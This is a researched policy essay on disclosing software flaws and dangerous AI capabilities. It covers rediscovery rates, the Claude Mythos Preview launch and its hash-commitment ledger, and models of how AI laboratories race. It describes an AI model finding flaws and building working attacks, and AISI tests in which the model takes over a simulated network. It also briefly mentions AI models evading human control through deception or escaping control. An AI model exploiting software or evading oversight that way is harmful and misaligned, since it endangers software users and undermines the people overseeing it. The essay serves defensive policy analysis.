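A small annual chance of rediscovery adds up if an agency keeps a flaw for years. At 5.7% a year, the chance over five years is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25%. At 12.7% a year, it is about 49%. At 20%, the top of the range that Herr and colleagues later revised, it is about 67%.

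These calculations assume that a flaw is as likely to be found in its fifth year as in its first, which is doubtful. In both Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. Easy flaws turn up quickly, and one that has survived for three years is probably hard to find. So 67% looks too high for an old flaw. But 25% looks too low for a new one, because RAND's yearly stock included many flaws that had already lasted for years. Ablon separately estimated that the flaws stayed out of public knowledge for an average of 6.9 years. On the exponential curve behind that average, about half become public within five years, though not always because someone else found them.

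Ablon sees an argument for each side in these results. If software contains a huge number of flaws, fixing one does little to stop a determined attacker. But even a small chance of rediscovery may be too much when the damage could be very large. For EternalBlue the second argument seems much stronger, because hospitals worldwide used the flawed software and the flaw let an attack spread from machine to machine. An agency could more reasonably keep a flaw secret if only a foreign army uses the product.

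### When AI does the searching

All of this data comes from a time when finding a serious flaw usually took a skilled person. Herr and colleagues noted that a widely available testing tool makes rediscovery more likely, because criminals can run it too. A capable AI model is a much more general tool of this kind. Two groups that run the same model on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws, whereas two human experts may look in different places. The rediscovery rate should therefore rise with the number of people who can use a good model, including people with no particular talent for hacking.

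No published study seems to have measured the new rediscovery rate, so any figure is a guess. If the rate rose to 50% a year, the chance of rediscovery would be about 29% within six months and 97% within five years. Schneier's six-month limit would then be rather lenient, though it must have looked severe to the NSA in 2017.

An agency could partly measure the risk that others will find the flaws it is keeping secret by running each new model on the affected software. If a model on public sale finds one, "nobody but us" is no longer a plausible reason for silence. The agency learns less if the model fails, because a larger computing budget might change the result.

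AI also puts pressure on the people who write patches. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, almost none of the flaws the model had found were fixed. A 90-day deadline works on a company that could fix a flaw but has other priorities, though it doesn't give more time to a volunteer who maintains a popular program at weekends and has just received forty valid reports. If finders publish on schedule anyway, they will give attackers a list of unfixed flaws, but if they always wait for a fix, developers can again delay indefinitely.

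The best response is probably to keep the deadlines but send maintainers more help along with the reports, such as a tested patch. Finders can also prioritize the worst flaws. Herr and colleagues suggest that when two flaws are equally severe, the maker should first fix the one others are more likely to find, and AI makes that advice more useful. These measures don't ensure that users install patches, which much of the English health service failed to do in 2017.

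Ablon's argument for keeping flaws secret depends partly on there being so many that fixing one hardly matters. If defenders can use AI to find and fix most of the serious flaws in a program, each disclosure would take away a larger share of what attackers have left. But patching would have to keep up with discovery.

### Reporting capabilities as well as flaws

Defenders would also want to know early about a model that can find thousands of flaws. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a policy proposal that drew on interviews with 66 experts, adapts the system for disclosing software flaws to dangerous abilities in AI models. "Dual-use" here means an ability can cause serious harm but may also help defenders. The examples, taken from a US executive order then in force, are helping non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws automatically,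 and evading human control through deception.

The proposal has three roles: finders, a coordinator and defenders. Finders, who might be the developer's own staff, outside testers or government evaluators, discover the capability and report it to the coordinator. The coordinator, preferably a body inside the US government, sorts the reports and passes the important ones to defenders, chosen according to the danger. For a biological risk, they might include the health department and companies that make DNA to order. For a model that could escape control, the most important defender may be the developer itself.

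In the proposal's main example, a company discovers partway through training that a model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA, the American cybersecurity agency. CISA checks the result and informs the National Security Council while the company tightens security around the model. Government agencies and the company then use the model to find flaws in power grids and other essential systems so operators can patch them. A year later an adversary builds a similar model and uses it to attack, with little effect. The plan is sensible, but the ending is optimistic about how much anyone can patch in a year. After the WannaCry attack, the English health service could not say how many appointments it had lost.

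The proposal gives more realistic reasons why people might not report. Companies fear that a government office will leak their trade secrets, and they are unsure whether antitrust law lets them share test results with each other. A tester who gets a model to produce nuclear secrets might break the law just by receiving them. Many of the experts also thought existing definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Vague rules can lead cautious companies to report everything, which would overwhelm the coordinator, while others report nothing.

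Parts of such a system have appeared since. California's confidential summaries of the risks from internal models give developers a reporting channel, and the UK's AI Security Institute can act as a finder, as it did when it tested Mythos Preview. To protect people, someone must then warn the hospital or the DNA company in time for it to act. A state emergency office that receives a summary can help only if it has staff who can understand the warning and knows whom to call.

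Capabilities also lack a clear end point like the patch for a software flaw. Defenders may need years to improve the screening of DNA orders, and could always use more time. The proposal aims to give them as much time as possible before the public finds out, which is a good reason for a delay but could become an excuse for permanent secrecy. A reporting system for capabilities therefore needs a publication date too, or at least a date when someone outside the company and the coordinator reviews the case for waiting. The natural choice is when other developers are likely to have the same capability, because after that secrecy mostly keeps the information from people who could have used it to protect themselves.

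## Claude Mythos Preview: announcing a capability and withholding the model

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue almost any passage of text fluently, but declined to release the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. Critics replied that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger and enjoying the publicity, and that academics could not check the model without being able to run it. OpenAI published a small version at once and larger ones in May and August. That August, two researchers from Brown University released their own model of about the same size as the full GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model in November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Nobody could show whether the nine-month delay had prevented any harm.

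Anthropic faced a similar choice in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, but with better evidence of danger. OpenAI had worried about what people might do with fluent text, whereas Anthropic could point to flaws in particular programs, which their maintainers could confirm and repair. But Anthropic could not safely show most of these flaws to anyone else, so it faced the same accusation of hype.

### From internal use to a public version

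Anthropic's staff had been using the model for about a month when details of an upcoming release leaked. On 26 March, *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had left them in an unsecured data store with other internal files. Given the date, the release was probably Mythos Preview.

The company announced the model on 7 April, along with Project Glasswing, a programme that gave selected organisations access to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. They could use the model to find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million of free usage and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It did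 not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but hoped to release similar models once it had safeguards that could block their most dangerous output.

At first the partners had to keep their findings inside the programme. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* quotes Congressman Josh Gottheimer's objection that "no entity should be contractually restricted from warning others". Anthropic changed the terms in May to let partners share findings with regulators, industry bodies and the public (Quartz, 2026). According to Tech Brew, a spokeswoman said that partners had originally asked for the confidentiality. Their request would explain why Anthropic would keep a bank's flaws confidential, but it doesn't explain why the bank would need permission to warn others.

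On 22 May, Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that no company, Anthropic included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5, which Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) describes as the first model of this tier that anyone could use. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that a different model, Opus 4.8, answers certain questions about cybersecurity and biology in place of Fable 5. Diverting whole subjects is a fairly crude safeguard, which may be why Anthropic could introduce it so soon after saying that no company had adequate ones.

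Anthropic also released Mythos 5 to a small group of customers who already had Mythos Preview. AWS (2026) describes Mythos 5 as the same model without those safety filters. So the public got most of the model's general ability 63 days after the announcement, but its hacking skill stayed restricted. In October Anthropic began letting security professionals apply for three levels of access to that skill.

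### What the public could check

In April Anthropic revealed that the model existed and published its benchmark scores and a 244-page system card. It also described a few flaws that maintainers had already patched, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many video services rely on. Anthropic withheld the model itself and the details of the unpatched flaws, which made up more than 99% of the total.

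The most widely repeated claim, that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, was among the hardest to check. flyingpenguin's *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a critical post on a security blog, points out that the long system card contains no count of zero-days. The figure comes from the announcement and from the technical post by Carlini and colleagues, who conceded that secrecy made some of their claims difficult to verify and offered hash commitments as a partial substitute.

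### How a hash commitment works

A hash function is a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Anthropic used a standard function called SHA-3, in four steps:

1. Anthropic writes a report on a flaw and runs the file through SHA-3.
2. It publishes the result, a fingerprint 56 characters long, and keeps the report secret.
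3. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the report.
4. Anyone can run the published report through SHA-3 and compare the result with the original fingerprint.

If the two match, Anthropic had that exact report when it published the fingerprint.

The fingerprint doesn't help attackers because nobody knows a practical way to recover the report from it. Attackers could only guess the contents and test each guess. This would be easy if Anthropic had fingerprinted only the name of a program, since an attacker could try every name, but nobody is going to guess a long technical report word for word.

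Anthropic can't swap in another report either. It would need to prepare two different files with the same fingerprint, and the best general method takes about 2¹¹², or 5 × 10³³, attempts for a fingerprint of this length. A computer making a billion billion attempts per second would need more than 160 million years.

A match therefore proves little more than that Anthropic had the file on a given date. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the secret files "could be empty". Once Anthropic publishes a report, experts can judge whether the flaw is real, but the fingerprint doesn't show how severe it is or whether a person or a model found it. The April post listed 15 fingerprints, some of them for separate documents about the same flaw, which is too few to establish a total in the thousands.

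A company could also abuse the method by fingerprinting a hundred doubtful reports, revealing the three that turned out well and never mentioning the others. Anthropic's public ledger of fingerprints, launched in May, makes this harder. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says the company never removes a fingerprint, even when it withdraws the finding. Readers can therefore count the withdrawn reports, although they can't read any that Anthropic withdrew before revealing them.

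According to Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026), the ledger's "date committed" comes from the company's own records and may be earlier than the date it calculated or listed the fingerprint. An outsider can therefore be sure only that Anthropic had the report by the time someone else could have saved a copy of the ledger.

Carlini and colleagues also promised that Anthropic would replace each of the April fingerprints with the document no later than 135 days (90 plus 45) after reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. For a flaw reported on the day of the announcement, the deadline was 20 August. But this period starts only when Anthropic reports the flaw, so unreported flaws have no deadline. According to the dashboard, many confirmed flaws remain unreported because the company and its partners lack the capacity to report them.

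### How serious were the flaws?

Since the fingerprints could not show severity, Anthropic relied on professional security contractors it had hired to check the reports. They checked 198 and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and to within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues said that if this held for the remaining findings, there would be more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands of high-severity ones.

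Larger checks gave weaker results. By 22 May reviewers, nearly all from six outside firms, had examined 1,752 flaws that the model rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. The dashboard of 2 November reports 88% exact agreement, very close to the April result, but only across 1,868 findings that had all reached the ledger. Among these findings, the model called 302 flaws critical. The outside firms agreed on only 170 of them, or 56%, and moved most of the others down to high.

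In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data about software flaws, compared the maintainers' severity ratings with the model's wherever the ledger gave both. The model had rated 91.5% of these flaws high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Anthropic says the ratings differ because maintainers often apply rules specific to their own project that the model doesn't have. That is reasonable, but maintainers also know best how others use their software.

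The claim of thousands still holds after these corrections. By May the model had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software high or critical. If reviewers confirmed 62.4% of them, that would leave nearly 3,900, not counting what the partners found in their own products. The claim about critical flaws is more doubtful.

### Testing the skill itself

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had access to Mythos Preview and tested its hacking skill directly. On expert-level puzzles that no model could complete before April 2025, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. AISI also ran a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network, which no model had finished on a small computing budget. Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 of the 32 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

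AISI's conclusion was narrower than Anthropic's warning. The simulated network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The result therefore shows that the model could take over a small, weakly defended network once it had been given access, but not that it could beat a well-run security team. The model also failed to complete a second simulation, of industrial systems. In AISI's later tests, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first simulation in six of ten attempts and the second in three. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the first in three of ten.

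Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks and estimated that the version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the same trend. Some sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on several tests and had launched without causing a catastrophe. Epoch AI found that some of these comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that other tests were too easy to separate the two models.

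Those benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes one that researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd built around 41 flaws in browser software. Mythos Preview reached the highest level on 21 of them, and no other model reached it on any under the same conditions. Anthropic tested its own models, but the benchmark's creators checked the results and transcripts.

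The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws is weaker. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organisations recorded, and in May 2026 the number was 262% above the 2025 level. The increase coincided with Project Glasswing, but also with a huge increase in spending on the search, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. The startup Aisle reports that even some small public models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it among millions of lines of code.

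### The case for holding the model back

Anthropic's argument for withholding the model depended on the model's skill at building attacks, for which the evidence is strongest. Carlini and colleagues report that engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. If anyone could buy such a model, many more people could attack software while its maintainers were still writing patches. Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to benefit more in the long run, as they did from earlier automated testing tools, but think attackers could have the advantage at first.

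Withholding the model could only give defenders more time. Cheng and colleagues expected in May that models of this kind would become widely available within 6 to 12 months. The benefit therefore depends on how many flaws defenders could repair in that period and whether they chose the important ones.

### Was the warning marketing?

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) says that the lack of evidence at launch made Garrity wonder if the project was "more of an overhyped marketing campaign". flyingpenguin's *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing Independent Security Assessment* (2026) says that Anthropic expanded the project while filing confidentially for a stock-market listing at a valuation near a trillion dollars. It also says that nobody could reproduce the company's claims, because the company published no steps for doing so.

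Anthropic had a motive to exaggerate, because a company that sells AI models benefits when people believe they are powerful, even if the reason is fear. It might answer that refusing to sell a product is an expensive way to advertise it, but the expense is only weak evidence of sincerity. The $100 million consisted of credits for Anthropic's own model, which presumably cost the company less than that to supply. Partners who used up their credits would pay $25 per million tokens they sent to the model and $125 per million it generated.

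AISI's tests and the academic benchmarks are much better evidence, and they support the central warning. The accusation of hype applies better to Anthropic's claims about severity. In April it spoke of thousands of serious flaws when its contractors had reviewed 198 reports. Anthropic disclosed that number, but someone reading the headline would not have guessed it. The warning could be both sincere and good for business, and that seems the most likely explanation for most of what Anthropic said about the model's skill.

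### Who got the head start

The choice of partners raised a separate objection, which would hold even if every claim about the model were true. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026) objects that a single company was deciding which parts of the world's infrastructure to defend first. That company will inevitably overlook some flaws, perhaps in hospital software, and the patients harmed will have had no say in the decision. The essay also notes that OpenAI soon restricted one of its models, GPT-5.4-Cyber.

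There was good reason for Project Glasswing to start with companies like Apple and Microsoft, because a patch from either protects an enormous number of people. But CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security services, and they received a tool that their smaller competitors did not have. JPMorganChase could examine its systems before most other banks could. Anthropic's announcement mentions discussions with US officials but no outside body that approved the list of companies. It suggests that an independent organisation might eventually take over the work, which would have been better from the beginning, though it would have taken time to set up.

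*Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that the company expanded the group in June. The May change to the confidentiality rules probably mattered more to those still outside the group, because a partner could now at least tell a hospital without access to the model about a danger they shared.

### Counting the fixes

Outsiders can't measure most of what the partners achieved, because companies often repair their own products without saying who or what found the flaw. Mozilla is an exception. It found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6. For open-source software, Anthropic publishes its own running totals, which cover Mythos Preview and other Claude models:

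| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in the ledger | 27 | 217 |

In November, Infosecurity Magazine widely publicized the lowest of these figures. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that the ledger listed only 217 flaws as fixed after seven months, with another 4,866 reported to maintainers. VulnCheck also complained that the ledger had gained only 15 fixes since early September. Anthropic had not replied by publication.

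Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared this with Anthropic's dashboard and found that both numbers were right but measured different things. The dashboard counts 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, but the ledger lists only 217 of these as "fixed". Garrity had noted in September that the dashboard's figure was 421, so by that measure maintainers patched about 208 more flaws in the two months when VulnCheck counted 15.

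VulnCheck also misread the ledger's roughly 1,600 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as two of its own findings that turned out to be the same bug. So Anthropic had been counting some flaws twice, and it lowered three of its totals in November as a result.

Even on the more generous count, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws reported to them. Some reports were recent, and Anthropic may have missed some patches. But several maintainers had already told Anthropic in May that they were short of time, and some had asked it to slow down. Reporting was slow too. Between May and November, the list of possible flaws grew by about 91 a day, while Anthropic reported about 21 a day to maintainers. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) said that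 its staff and contractors had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 possible flaws.

Anthropic responded partly by letting maintainers receive unchecked reports if they wanted everything at once. This gets warnings out faster but leaves volunteers to reject the bad ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the first 34 he assessed or published, 19 were not security flaws and six were minor. Curl is among the most heavily checked programs in the world, so other projects would probably benefit more from the same service.

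VulnCheck counted 442 published flaws that it could credit to Anthropic in 2026. Attackers are known to have exploited two of them. Garrity takes this as evidence that the danger was exaggerated. But a successful programme would also keep the number of exploited flaws low, because attackers should rarely manage to exploit flaws that defenders find and patch first.

### Which commitments has Anthropic opened?

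Anthropic was slow to publish the documents behind its commitments. On 17 July, the April post still showed all 15 fingerprints without these documents, although the 135-day limit had not yet expired for any flaw reported on or after the day of the announcement. Anthropic also took months to update its ledger, first doing so around the end of August. In June, Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten findings had passed the 90-day mark without any details appearing, and that 168 more would reach it within a month.

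Since then Anthropic has opened many more entries. By September the ledger identified 202 fixed flaws in 113 projects, and in November the dashboard listed flaws in Linux, OpenSSL, LibreOffice and many other programs. For these, anyone can download the underlying file and check its fingerprint. One entry describes a flaw in Firecracker, Amazon's software for running virtual machines, that resembles the virtual-machine flaw Carlini and colleagues fingerprinted in April. Confirming that they are the same flaw requires the original April document, because the ledger uses a different file format and a longer fingerprint.

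The opened entries also show a drawback of waiting, which is that others can find the same flaws in the meantime. In 18 cases a maintainer had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it, and Aisle had found and provided a fix for an OpenSSL flaw well before Anthropic's report. Attackers may be finding some of the same flaws without telling anyone. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the 90-day deadline for flaws the company reports from 1 January 2027. The new deadline is 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, with possible extensions.

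## How a rival reacts to learning of a capability

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview partly so that people would fix their software, but its competitors could read the announcement too. A laboratory that learns of a rival's advance might rush to match it and cut safety work to save time. It might also decide that it is too far behind to try, or relax because it had feared something worse. Researchers have built several mathematical models of this reaction, which give different answers about whether a race is safer when the competitors know each other's strength, partly because the models rest on different assumptions about how much a small lead is worth.

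### When knowledge makes a race more dangerous

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) imagined several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, each tempted to skimp on safety to win. They found that more teams, more enmity between teams and, surprisingly, more information can each raise the danger.

In the simplest case, two teams know the capability gap between them. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Losing to a rival that avoids disaster is worth 1 − η, where η (enmity) measures how much the team minds losing. A team's safety level is its chance of avoiding disaster if it wins, and each unit of safety reduces its performance in the race by one unit. The team that is behind will cut its safety until winning is worth no more to it than losing, which happens when its safety level is 1 − η times the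 leader's. To stay in front, the leader must then cut its own safety level to at most the capability gap divided by η.

If η is 0.9 and the gap is 0.45, the leader can maintain a safety level of 0.5, so the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If the gap is 0.09, the chance is 90%. Once the gap reaches 0.9, the leader can be perfectly safe and still win. Two closely matched teams may therefore be better off not knowing how close they are.

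### How much is a small lead worth?

This calculation assumes that the team with the better performance always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, dropped that assumption because research involves luck. They define performance as capability minus whatever a team gives up for safety, and decisiveness, written m, as how strongly a lead in performance raises the chance of winning. A team that leads by d wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−md)). If m is 0, each team has an equal chance of winning and neither gains by reducing safety. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time and a lead of 0.5 about 95%. As m grows without limit, the slightest lead always wins, and the result is the same as in the earlier calculation.

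One study compared races in which each side knows only its own capability with races in which both capabilities are public. When capabilities are private, weak sides cause most of the danger, because a weak side expects to be behind and takes risks to go faster, while a strong one can be careful. When capabilities are public, the danger comes from closely matched sides.

When decisiveness is moderate, private information is more dangerous than public information. Two sides that know they are closely matched still hold back, because cutting corners would raise their chance of winning too little to justify the risk, whereas weak sides that don't know their rival's capability keep gambling. Public information becomes more dangerous only when fairly small leads nearly settle the race. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with capabilities ranging from 0 to 1.44 and η at 0.9, the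 switch comes at a decisiveness of m = 6.

Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be low when researchers are unsure what will work and to rise as they become more certain. In a plain-language summary of their work, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager conclude that publicity about capabilities seems helpful at least in the early, uncertain stages. AI companies are now much surer of their methods than in 2016, so the case for publicity may be weakening. The risk also rises if the loser can cause a disaster too, because each side then gains less from its own caution. This condition fits AI fairly well, since a laboratory in second place also runs powerful models.

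The historical evidence is mixed. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the missile race of the late 1950s as a case of private information. In October 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviets were far ahead. By 1961 the Americans had learned that they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviets had four. But the Americans then built more than 1,000 by 1965, so most of their missiles came after they knew they were ahead. The launch of Sputnik, also in October 1957, is a better example of a public display starting a race. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority before Sputnik, but the United States launched its own satellite four months after it.

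*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tests people's reactions more directly, using data from 338 people who played a simplified race in pairs. In each round a player took either a safe step or an unsafe one, which went one and a half times as far but raised that player's own risk of a setback. Players were more likely to choose the unsafe step if their opponent had just done so. Falling behind seemed to encourage it too, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. Both preregistered predictions failed, so these patterns need to be confirmed by another experiment. If they hold, learning that a rival has cut corners may provoke unsafe choices at least as much as learning that the rival is ahead.

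### A warning that two audiences hear

In these models the racers cannot choose how much their rivals know. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, notes that a recent working paper by the economists Biais, Landier and Vives makes the same assumption. Ding's model instead lets a laboratory decide whether to speak.

Laboratory A has tested a model and may have found proof that the model can do something dangerous. Only A knows whether its own research is advanced. If A has the proof, it can stay silent or publish a warning that proves the danger but does not directly reveal how advanced A is. Defenders who hear the warning protect their systems, which makes an accident less likely. Laboratory B also hears it and either keeps to its planned schedule or speeds up.

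In Ding's numerical example, the payoffs are as follows:

- B gains 10 by speeding up if A is advanced, because B can still catch up and share the market, and gains nothing if A is not. Speeding up costs B 3, plus another 3 if the danger is real. After a warning, B therefore comes out 4 ahead if A is advanced and 6 behind if it is not.
- A receives a return, b, for warning. This includes the value to A of a lower accident risk and any outside reward, such as a subsidy. A also pays the cost of checking and editing the report, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 12.
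- If B speeds up, A loses 3 if it is advanced and 1 if it is not, because an advanced laboratory has a more valuable lead to protect.

The last of these payoffs explains why advanced laboratories stay silent more often. If B speeds up with probability x, an advanced laboratory reports only when the cost of reporting is below b − 3x, while any other laboratory reports when the cost is below b − x. When the cost is between these thresholds, only the less advanced of two laboratories with the same proof of danger will report it.

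B knows this and has to guess whether A, the laboratory warning it, is advanced. B benefits on average from speeding up if the chance that A is advanced is above 60%, because at 60% the expected gain (0.6 × 4) equals the expected loss (0.4 × 6). Of the laboratories with proof of danger, 70% are advanced.

Suppose b is 4. If B never sped up after a warning, both kinds of laboratory would report equally often and 70% of warnings would come from advanced ones, so B would do better to speed up. If B always sped up, advanced laboratories would report only 8.3% of the time and others 25%. Only about 44% of warnings would then come from advanced laboratories, so B would do better not to speed up. The outcome is stable only if B speeds up after 60.61% of warnings. Advanced laboratories then report 18.18% of the time and others 28.28%, so exactly 60% of warnings come from advanced laboratories and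 B is indifferent between speeding up and not. B need not choose at random, since Ding shows that a similar pattern appears if rivals have different costs and only some of them find it worth speeding up.

### When more warnings do more harm

A warning lowers the chance of an accident by 3 percentage points, but B's acceleration raises it by 4. Whether warnings help overall depends on how often B responds, and B responds more often as b rises. The table gives Ding's results for several values of b. The reporting rates in the top two rows are calculated from Ding's formulas.

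| Return from warning (b) | Advanced laboratories that report | Others that report | B speeds up after a public warning | Change in accident risk, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 (no outside reward) | 3.4% | 5.3% | 11.4% | −0.0202 |
| 2.475 (lowest risk) | 11.25% | 17.5% | 37.5% | −0.0394 |
| 4 | 18.18% | 28.28% | 60.61% | −0.0244 |
| 7 | 33.33% | 50% | 100% | +0.0767 |
| 4, plus a confidential channel | 31.25% | 32.64% | 8.33% | −0.1593 |

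These changes are small compared with the example's initial 3.6% chance of an accident, partly because only one project in five has a danger to report, but their direction matters more than their size. A modest reward leads laboratories to share useful warnings they would otherwise withhold. Once b passes 4.95, the harm from extra racing outweighs the benefit of the extra warnings.

In Ding's model, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk of an accident if the laboratory gets no outside reward for issuing them. A laboratory that knows a rival may respond would give something up to warn people only if it expected the warning to make an accident less likely. But publicity counts as an outside reward, so if critics are right that Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview was also good marketing, the company's willingness to issue it is weaker evidence that the warning made anyone safer.

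A regulator who checked only the published warnings could easily miss the harm, since they would see more warnings, all accurate, and might conclude that the subsidy had worked. As b rises from 0.75 to 4, the share of warnings that come from advanced laboratories stays at 60%, but B becomes five times as likely to respond to each one.

If returns are very low (b is 1 or less), there can also be an outcome in which no laboratory ever warns, because each expects B to treat any warning as a sign of a big advance. Ding argues that this outcome is fragile, since a less advanced laboratory would have more to gain by warning.

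The confidential channel does much better. It reaches fewer defenders, so a private report lowers accident risk by 2 points rather than 3, but B never sees it. A private report returns 3.75, against 4 for a public one. An advanced laboratory will report publicly for the extra 0.25 only if B rarely responds. Since B's response would lower the laboratory's return by 3, it will accept at most a 0.25 / 3, or 8.33%, chance of one. About a third of the advanced laboratories that report do so privately, and the rest can warn publicly with much less fear of pursuit. This is a good argument for the coordinator recommended in earlier proposals on dangerous AI capabilities, provided the coordinator doesn't leak.

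### Three assumptions behind the result

B speeds up because it can still catch A. Ding notes that if A's lead were out of reach, news of it would discourage B, and A might have a reason to advertise it. Rivals can also respond by changing what they work on. Kim and Poggi (2025), in *Strategic Concealment in Innovation Races*, study firms that can either research a better method or develop a product with the old one. In some conditions, a firm that learns its rival has the better method abandons its own research and rushes to finish with the old method. An AI laboratory that reacted this way might rush out a product based on its existing model, which could be dangerous even if its research slowed down.

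Ding also assumes that nobody can fake a warning. In April 2026, outsiders could not check most of the flaws that Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found. If B did not believe in the danger, it would no longer expect the extra loss of 3 that holds it back, and it would speed up whenever the chance that A was advanced exceeded 30%, rather than 60%. Doubts about the danger might also make B doubt that A was advanced, so the overall effect is unclear.

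The assumption that a warning contains no direct report of capability is the least realistic one for Mythos Preview, because Anthropic published benchmark scores alongside its warning. Ding does not calculate what happens when warnings reveal capability, but the same numbers can be used to do so. Suppose b is 4 and every warning reveals whether A is advanced. B then speeds up after every warning from an advanced laboratory and ignores the others. Advanced laboratories report only 8.3% of the time, but the rest report 33.3% of the time without provoking B. Accident risk falls by about 0.048 points, roughly twice as much as when B has to guess. The extra openness helps in this example because B no longer speeds up in response to laboratories that aren't advanced.

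It is hard to test any of this on the Mythos announcement. A week later, OpenAI expanded its own restricted-access programme for cybersecurity, but the programme had existed since February, and giving defenders more access isn't the kind of acceleration Ding means. Ding concedes that no one can tell from public records whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

### The rumour about Navier–Stokes

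OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a clearer case of reacting to a rival. The Navier–Stokes equations model how fluids move, and for about 90 years nobody knew whether they could break down for a fluid that starts out moving smoothly. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a $1 million prize. OpenAI says its researchers heard on 1 September that someone had solved two of these problems. They had been training a powerful new model since 28 August, and they set it to work on all the unsolved ones.

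Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company's work on the fluid equations began after rumours that Anthropic's models had solved a major problem: "We were curious if ours could do it too." The group of agents that succeeded, about 10,000 working at once, proved within 88 hours that the equations can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the effort cost millions of dollars.

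The rumour was wrong. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had instead solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. OpenAI learned this only when it contacted them after finishing its own proof. It had spent millions of dollars pursuing a result that its rival did not have, much as the US Air Force had worried about missiles that the Soviets had not built.

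The episode supports one of Ding's assumptions, that a laboratory will redirect a lot of computing within days of hearing about a rival's progress. It offers little evidence about safety warnings, because nobody had chosen to disclose anything and the rumour contained no evidence of danger that might have made OpenAI hesitate. OpenAI also had a new model that it wanted to test, so it might have tried these problems soon anyway.

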